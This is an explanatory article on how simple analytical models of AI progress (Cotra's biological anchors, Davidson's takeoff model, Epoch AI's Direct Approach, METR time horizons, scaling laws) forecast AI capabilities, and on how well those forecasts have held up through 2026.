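# The track record of simple analytical models of AI progress

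## What the models are and how a forecast can be checked

A simple analytical model of AI progress is a small set of explicit equations that link inputs, such as money, chips and researchers, to AI's capabilities or its effects on research and the economy. Since about 2020, researchers at foundations, institutes and universities have built several, mostly to estimate when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work and how abruptly that will happen. The best known comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

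Each model covers part of the same causal chain. Money buys chips, chips supply computation, and better methods get more out of the same computation. Computation and methods together set how capable an AI system is. Its capability determines which tasks AI can take over, and those tasks affect how fast the economy grows. Some models include a feedback loop, because AI might also take over AI research.

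### Measuring the inputs

Modellers measure computation, or "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A processor that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second needs a little over three years to perform 10²³ FLOP, while a thousand of them working together need about 28 hours. OpenAI used roughly 10²³ FLOP to train its 2020 language model GPT-3, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

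Totals this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is 25 times GPT-3's total, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more.

Developers use training compute to produce a model, inference compute to run the finished model for users, and experiment compute to try out ideas at smaller scale. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP available in a year might put a fifth into one large training run and divide the rest between customers and a few hundred experiments. Training happens once per model, but inference compute grows with the number of copies in use. Cotra's central estimate was that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP to do what a person does in a second, so a million copies working at human speed would need chips that deliver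 10²² FLOP per second.

Better methods make a FLOP worth more, and effective compute captures this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI could go from doing some tasks to doing all of them, wrote the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent)

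If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, software efficiency has risen from 1 to 10, and a run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander, using Epoch AI's data, says physical compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. That is 0.56 plus 0.48 orders of magnitude, or between ten- and elevenfold a year.

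A growth rate can also be stated as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every log 2 / log *g* years, so one that triples each year doubles about every seven and a half months. Modellers use both forms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

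### From compute to capability and beyond

The step from inputs to capability is usually a threshold. Epoch AI built its Direct Approach model of 2023 around a single inequality. Transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

where A is the gain from algorithms, I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and T is the effective compute that transformative AI requires. In 2023, by Epoch AI's starting figures, a run cost about $60 million and a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that T is 10³⁰. The gap is then 4.6 orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in four and a half years, and growth of threefold a year takes nearly ten. Neither the equation nor the threshold has changed between the two answers.

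The value of T came from *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which extrapolated the measured relation between a language model's size, its data and its errors. This method gives an upper bound on the compute needed, but the date comes only from the other three terms.

Many of these models end at full automation, the point at which AI can do every task in a stated set. Davidson's set is all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from the switch and could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run a copy in place of every person now doing the work. An AI that could do nine of ten equally valuable tasks would have reached 90% automation, as would one that could do all ten but only had the chips to replace nine tenths of the workers. Davidson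 roughly estimates that automating 20% of the labour in the world economy is worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour.

Other modellers choose a smaller set of tasks. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario published in 2025, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, faster and more cheaply. Eth and Davidson model the automation of AI research and development in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates AI's economic effects from the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks, without using compute as an input.

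| Model | Year | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | When might a developer be able to afford the compute for a transformative model? | Median 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2023 | How long from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? | Median about 3 years, if full automation comes by 2100 |
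| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | 2023 | When does effective compute pass the level that transformative AI requires, if trends continue? | Median 2029, with 57% by 2030 |
| Acemoglu, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | 2024 | How much will AI raise productivity in ten years? | At most 0.66% in total |
| Kwa and colleagues, time horizon | 2025 | How long a software task can AI complete, and how fast is that length growing? | Doubling about every 7 months, with month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031 |
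| AI 2027, timelines | 2025 | When will a leading AI company have a superhuman coder? | Substantial probability by 2027, which later corrections lowered |
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | 2025 | If AI automates AI research, does progress speed up? | Feedback could outweigh diminishing returns |

The forecasts are less comparable than they look in a table. Cotra's date is the year when the compute becomes affordable, which need not be the year when anyone builds the AI model, let alone when the economy changes.

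### Four ways to be wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong input value. Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would double the worth of a FLOP every two to three years, roughly 30% growth a year. According to measurements that Alexander cites, it tripled each year. Over ten years, 30% growth compounds to a factor of 14 and tripling to a factor of 59,000, a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Cotra acknowledged in the report that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of its four main components. When she released the draft, she told readers that most of the work so far had gone into the model's structure and that many input values were not well estimated.

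A wrong equation is harder to spot, because two equations can fit all the data so far and still give different forecasts. Suppose the first doubling of task length takes seven months. If the doubling time is constant, ten doublings take 70 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 19 months rather than 21, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. But ten doublings then take only 46 months, and task length reaches infinity by month 70. The AI 2027 forecasters added an appendix on how much their dates depend on this choice.

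An equation can also be wrong in a deeper way, if its quantities do not combine as the model assumes. Davidson's framework treats every algorithmic advance as a multiplier on compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's similar assumption, arguing that some new method would come along that no multiplier could represent. In February 2026, Alexander judged that no such method had appeared. That is decent evidence for the equation over the range of compute that developers have covered, but weaker evidence beyond it.

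Modellers can also leave a variable out. Alexander gives the example of training runs, which developers have made longer each year. Neither Cotra nor Davidson included this growth. Training length multiplies the other factors, so leaving it out amounts to setting its growth to zero, and the omission is as easy to fix as a wrong input. Other omissions need new equations. Davidson lists several, including the data and practice environments that AI learns from and the delay between building a system and using it. A delay shifts every later step in the chain by an unknown number of years, rather than multiplying the other factors.

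The last kind of error is predicting an outcome too loosely defined to check. It is hard to say when a change "as profound as the Industrial Revolution" has happened, since the Industrial Revolution itself is hard to date. Cotra's report adds a more precise definition in terms of world output, but readers have tended to leave it out, and Alexander scores the forecast as one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI can do will be hard to measure, partly because new tasks keep appearing in the economy.

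A numerical forecast can still be hard to check. Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far below the normal variation in productivity statistics, so nobody could identify AI's contribution from the official figures. Even with METR's carefully timed tasks, the result depends on whose working time is the measure. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own coding work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. That difference is two to four doublings, so the date at which AI reaches "month-long" tasks moves by between 16 and 29 months depending on whether the month is a contractor's or a staff member's.

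### Dated forecasts, conditional forecasts and re-runs

A dated forecast predicts when something will happen, so it can be proved wrong once the date passes. AI 2027 is one example, and its target year is about to begin. But most dated forecasts give a probability for a single event, so the result can only make them more or less credible. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and the Direct Approach gave 57% by 2030. If it arrives in time, the odds shift toward the Direct Approach by a factor of about seven, but if it doesn't, they shift toward Cotra's model by a factor of only about two. A missed date also doesn't show which part of the model was wrong.

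A conditional forecast has the form "if this, then that". Eth and Davidson's answer, for example, applies only once AI automates AI research. Davidson's three-year estimate likewise assumes that full automation comes by 2100, and it counts from the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Such a forecast cannot be proved wrong until its condition holds. In the meantime, critics can test the evidence for each link, for instance whether research effort has produced the gains that the equations require. The Direct Approach is less obviously conditional. Epoch AI described its output as what well-informed extrapolation implies, and warned that it was not the authors' overall view. The equation could still be sound if spending on chips stalled next year and 2029 passed without transformative AI.

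A re-run means computing an old model again with corrected inputs. Anyone can do this with Davidson's model by changing the parameters on Epoch AI's public website, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander reports that in 2025 John Crox put newer values, drawn from Epoch AI's measurements, into the model, which moved the date for AGI from Davidson's original median of 2043 to 2030. A shift that large suggests that most of the error in the original forecast came from its inputs.

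This does not show that the equations are right. Whoever re-runs the model decides which inputs to update, and some inputs, such as the share of research that present AI could do, are judgements rather than measurements. The new output is also still a forecast. Alexander is satisfied with 2030 because it matches what people now expect, but those expectations are not independent of these models. In its 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI thought it likely that the report had strongly influenced many AI safety researchers. Agreement between the corrected model and current opinion is therefore some evidence for the model, but weaker evidence than agreement with an event.

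Anyone checking a model also needs to know which version to check. Epoch AI revised the Direct Approach several times after publication. In October 2023 it replaced its range of 34% to 91% for yearly growth in spending with a much higher one, but the appendix specifying the simulation still lists a distribution that matches the old range.

### Scoring the models before full automation

The outcome that matters for most of these models is the automation of all cognitive work, which no AI system had achieved by December 2026. Evidence since 2020 can settle many questions about the inputs and some about the intermediate steps, such as growth in task length, but it cannot yet settle whether the models are right about full automation.

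The existing record is lopsided because a forecast of an early date can fail when the date passes, while a forecast of a late date can fail only if the event comes early. Cotra's median of 2052 therefore has not strictly failed. Alexander calls it no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, not with an outcome. He may well be right, given how far off the algorithm figure was. Even an early arrival would not count wholly against Cotra's method. Epoch AI's summary points out that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the year in which it becomes affordable could serve as a soft upper bound on the real date.

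Each time developers train a model with more compute than ever before and the world is not transformed, the lowest estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI become less likely. Epoch AI's Direct Approach accounts for this by lowering the probability of requirements near 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. These runs can't test estimates far above the compute anyone has used.

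Davidson's three-year interval is the hardest to score because it is unclear whether it has begun. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In 2023 Davidson put the share below 1%, reasoning that 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year, while estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. But revenue is a poor gauge of when AI reaches 20%, because the definition counts work that firms *could* hand over within a year if they made it a priority, and firms are often slower than that. AI could pass 20% well before revenue showed it, and the interval's starting date might become clear only years afterwards.

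## How much computation human-level AI would need

Every model that forecasts a date from compute needs an estimate of the compute requirement, which is the T in the Direct Approach's inequality. This is the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an AI able to do a stated kind of work, using algorithms as efficient as those of a chosen base year. Cotra chose 2020 and Epoch AI chose 2023, so their figures are in different units. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year in between, 10³⁰ FLOP in Epoch AI's model equals about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in Cotra's.

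Nobody can measure T, the computation human-level AI would need, until a model reaches it. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, every order of magnitude of error in T shifts the forecast date by 1/log₁₀ *g* years. That is 1.8 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson, and slightly less than one year at the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data. Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of T differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, so the dates they imply differ by about 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster.

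### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

The earliest forecasts of the computation needed used the brain's processing speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), estimated this speed at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used 10¹⁶ and expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010 and computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure around 2000, about a decade early, and Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's in 2011, roughly on time. None of these machines thought like a person, because they lacked the right program, and the estimates of the brain's speed did not include the computation needed to find it.

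Cotra made that cost the centre of her report by treating training as the search for the program. Her main line of argument has five premises:

1. Compute is the scarce input. Data, practice environments and research talent will follow if the compute is there.
2. A transformative model needs about as much processing power as a human brain, adjusted for how well engineers do compared with evolution. Cotra put the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the model at ten times that.
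3. The model's size follows from its processing power. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. From the ratios typical of 2020 networks, Cotra arrived at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
4. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters along a curve that researchers have already measured on smaller models.
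5. Each example must contain enough experience to show whether a small change made the model better or worse. Cotra called this length of experience the effective horizon.

Multiplying these together gives

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model performs in a subjective second (the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second), H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe the measured curve, with α near 0.8. Cotra worked a small case: a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With F at 10¹¹, an hour of play per example, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and K at 1,700, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. That explained, to Cotra, why nobody had done it yet.

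The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The argument for years is that evolution shaped the human ability to learn over generations that each lasted months or years. But a model might learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate, and carry those skills over to longer tasks. Cotra tried a compromise in which a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Because T is proportional to the horizon H, changing *q*, which is unmeasured, from 0.8 to 0.2 raises T by five orders of magnitude.

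Cotra therefore split the horizon into three ranges and added three further anchors.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median T, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's processing power, with about half a minute of experience per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
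| Medium horizon | The brain's processing power, with about nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's processing power, with about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | Higher still | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total computation directly, without a parameter count. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models need far more experience than children do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and by 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, roughly the rate of a nematode's nervous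 system.

Cotra had a good argument against the genome anchor, which assumes that training has to find only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-sized model that could pick up new video games would have cost a few million dollars to train in 2020, but researchers had tried and failed to build one.

### From the anchors to a year

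Cotra first adjusted for the amounts of compute that developers had already tried. She set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and discounted everything up to 10²⁷ FLOP on the grounds that some company would have found a transformative model in that range if one existed. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She weighted the anchors by judgement, giving an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon anchor or less would be enough, and said she could see how someone else might put it at a third.

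The forecast date is when the computation a project can buy reaches the amount required. The median requirement for the medium-horizon case is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, the requirement falls about a thousandfold by 2045, to 3 × 10³¹. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and, if that also doubles every two and a half years, 10²⁰ in 2045. Cotra assumed spending would rise until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which would be about $440 billion by then. That buys 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, so a medium-horizon model becomes affordable around 2045.

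Cotra calculated the share of the whole weighted mixture that came within budget each year. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 10% assigned to "none of these" does not come within budget this century. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put the original model's probability at about 15% by 2036 and moved the median from 2050 to 2040.

### The Direct Approach

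Epoch AI's model does without the brain. Its threshold is text that a human judge can't tell from an expert's. A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted it in 2022 as

L = E + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people don't write predictably. The remainder, L − E, has a second meaning. It is the average evidence, measured in log-odds, that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to work out whether a person or the model wrote the text. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about ln 100 / (L − E) tokens, so a better model takes longer to unmask. People are slower than the ideal judge, by a factor that Epoch AI guessed at 53.

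Suppose the AI has to go undetected for 21,000 tokens, the middle of Epoch AI's range and nearly four times the length of a typical scientific paper. Then L − E must fall to 53 × 4.6 / 21,000, or about 0.012. With Epoch AI's central constants, the most efficient mix of parameters and data for reaching that value takes about 10³² FLOP. Developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less computation than imitating experts' writing, so Epoch AI moves every estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a log scale, which lowers 10³² to 10³⁰.

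This method looks much simpler than using six rival anchors, but it shifts the uncertainty to its inputs rather than reducing it. The compute required rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the length of text, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch AI polled its staff for plausible lengths and got a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range corresponds to thirteen orders of magnitude of compute, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The slowdown factor also relies on a staff poll, and raising it reduces the compute required just as steeply.

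The argument also assumes that the fitted curve holds for models far larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and that a curve measured on internet text applies to science. Its last step is the hardest to defend: that a model able to write papers that pass as an expert's could also do the research behind them. Imitating a whole paper perfectly would take understanding, but a judge sees only the finished text, and much of the work of research never appears there.

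### Whether the anchors bear on the requirement at all

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's procedure outright. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander summarized the objection that there is no reason for an AI algorithm's efficiency to be anywhere near the brain's, just as cars don't move by contracting leg muscles and planes don't flap their wings. Yudkowsky also held that biology-inspired forecasts always land about thirty years ahead, whatever their inputs. The three forecasts above, at 22, roughly 25 and 30 years, loosely fit that claim.

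The objection applies to the second premise, the tenfold gap between brain and model. Cotra's support for it included a short comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use ten to a thousand times more energy and cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to make. Applying this result to AI assumes that the gap is about the same in every field. In the comments on Yudkowsky's later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the method as a bad way to predict timelines but better than all the others. Shah conceded that the evidence for a stable gap is small and fragile, and wrote that it would help to make more comparisons and to repeat the exercise for the technology of 2000 or 1950 to see whether the gap stays the same.

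Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about AI development that the report doesn't make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with critics about most of the method's weaknesses but still thought it useful for setting limits. The method is better supported as an upper limit. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a search at least as efficient needs no more computation than evolution used, plus whatever is needed to simulate an environment. This limit is loose, however, since Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projects that the largest training runs will pass 10⁴¹ FLOP only in the 2070s, not counting better algorithms. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view that somebody would find a method needing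 less computation long before then. Yudkowsky disputed that the middle of the distribution meant anything, and calling the method a bound largely concedes this.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had a different complaint, that the anchors added little to the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If they do, there will eventually be enough compute even to re-run evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one still calculated something useful from them. But he agreed with nostalgebraist's broader point that one or two inputs decide the result. The input that made the forecast wrong was algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing.

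The median estimate for the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training computation would cover that gap in 21 years if it grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, the old rate, and in 11 years at the corrected rate of 10.7-fold. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by about ten years, while switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one at the old rate brings it forward by six.

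### The middle anchor

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander defended the anchors by showing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. Alexander was unsure whether this showed the method working as intended or just good luck.

The forecast is robust to the outer anchors because of how Cotra distributed the weights. Cotra put 35% on the anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35% on everything above it, so the median of the mixture has to fall near the middle of the medium-horizon range. The median would have been the same if the nematode calculation had come out at 10⁵⁰. This robustness is therefore not evidence about whether 3 × 10³⁴ is close to the truth.

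Critics of Alexander's defence argued that averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, or when the process that generates the candidates is sound. If that process proposed the computation done by nematodes as a guide to training an AI, they said, readers should also have less trust in its less absurd proposals. David Roodman had already objected to the "ecumenical" blend of rival anchors in an early draft, which he reviewed for Open Philanthropy in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his review. The critics also disputed Alexander's view that no new kind of method had arrived. Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal by letting models compute for longer before they answer, and training compute doesn't measure that. Alexander counts this as a kink in the trend, too small to show up across twelve orders of magnitude.

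### Which anchors the evidence counts against

Comparing recent models with the anchors requires converting their compute to 2020 efficiency. Epoch AI projected the largest training run of 2025 at about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given performance, ranging from six to eight months. At those rates, five years of progress makes the 2025 run equivalent to between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's units. A run of the same size at the end of 2026 would be equivalent to three or four times as much.

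Cotra expected that by 2030 developers would be able to afford training runs of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and gave an 8% chance that this would be enough for a transformative model. Developers have reached that level several years early without producing one, which removes about that 8% and leaves the rest of the mixture unchanged. The lifetime anchor has lost more than half of its probability, because training runs have passed its median and no model has automated all cognitive work, but it had little weight in the mixture.

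Alexander also says that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving through tasks that take hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of experience behind each lesson in training. A model could learn from second-long predictions and still finish a day's work, and Cotra described this as one way the short-horizon anchor could turn out to be right. Recent progress is evidence for that anchor, and some evidence against the idea that useful work over long stretches requires year-long training episodes at 10³⁸ FLOP. It doesn't prove the short-horizon anchor right, because developers now also train models on whole tasks, which lengthens the average lesson.

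No training run at today's scale can test the evolution anchor, the 10% probability on "none of these" or the upper half of the long-horizon range. The Direct Approach's threshold cannot be tested until a model writes at length like an expert and economists can see whether research speeds up. If a system trained with 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms achieved full automation, it would refute every higher anchor. Even then, T could be lower than the amount used, because T is the smallest sufficient amount and the first developers to succeed may well have used more than they needed.

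## Whether more training compute predicts better models

An estimate of how much compute a capability requires can predict when it will arrive only if more compute reliably produces better models. This means that more compute has to make models better at predicting text, and better prediction has to make them more capable. Researchers have measured the first link closely since 2020. The second link has always had less support, and the way developers have trained models since late 2024 has weakened it further.

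### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs of different sizes, that gives a model's loss, or prediction error, from the resources that went into it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found a power law for each resource:

- loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and data is plentiful
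- loss ∝ D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data and the model is large enough
- loss ≈ (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute in FLOP, divided between model size and data in the best way

The loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times more compute reduces the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times more compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. By their formula, a developer with ten times more compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more text.

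In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models and corrected both the formula and the advice. With the constants filled in, their fit, which the Direct Approach later borrowed, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 × N^−0.34 + 410.7 × D^−0.28

and training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Given 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest loss comes from a model of about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Its loss is 1.69 + 0.22, or 1.91. Given 10²⁵ FLOP, the best model has 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, and its loss is 1.69 + 0.155, or about 1.85. Ten times more compute therefore removes 30% of the error that training can remove, but only 3% of the total, because the 1.69 is a floor that no amount of training lowers.

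The 2020 team had used the same schedule for adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) for runs of every length, which understated how much a small model could gain from more text. DeepMind tested the correction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it beat the company's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter of the text.

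The error was in an equation similar to ones that forecasters had relied on. In Cotra's formula for the biological anchors, the number of training examples rises as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. In Hoffmann's fit, the best amount of text rises as roughly the 1.2th power. At Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples and Hoffmann's gives about 2 × 10¹⁷, some 300 times more. That would raise her compute requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude and delay the forecast by about four and a half years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth she assumed. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond any model Hoffmann trained. The better-known correction, for algorithmic progress, moves the forecast earlier.

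### The loss curves that two laboratories published

For years the leading laboratories kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders could not check whether the trend held at the largest scales. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

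A model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. On that text, GPT-4o, released in 2024, has a loss of 0.904, which means it gave the actual next token a typical probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, a typical probability of 47%. An unreleased OpenAI model has a loss of 0.732.

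Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It then dropped steeply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

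Anthropic's curve has a similar bend. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives values of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, 0.250 in April 2026, and 0.225 for an internal model that November. The two companies' numbers can't be compared, because each depends on the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

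Neither curve tests a scaling law directly, because both plot loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Compute can't be reliably inferred from the loss either, because the result depends on the assumed loss floor. If Hoffmann's exponents apply to OpenAI's code, the fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 takes 17 times more effective compute with a floor of 0.5 and 220 times more with a floor of 0.65. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which floor is closer to the true value.

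The flat years probably aren't evidence against scaling. GPT-4o and the later models o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on much the same pretrained model. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied the research and chips it had accumulated. If so, the flat stretch shows only that the extra compute did not go into pretraining. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the average without any change in the model, and that the held-out text is a small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

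Raschka concludes that pretraining has not hit a plateau, and the 2026 figures from both companies support this. The figures do not show how much of the fall came from more FLOP and how much from better use of them.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that better use of compute can improve models a lot. Patel and Han took one publicly known model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text raised scores as much as 12 times the compute would, and better designs as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about 44 times the compute. But the largest of these runs was ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering of text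 to matter less for large models. They also think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible.

### From error to ability

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and developers adjust its parameters to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. The trained model uses more compute per answer because it writes out its reasoning, which the user may never see.

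OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compared GPT-4o and o1 on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 raised it to 93%. The last two gains came from more compute at run time, with no further training of o1.

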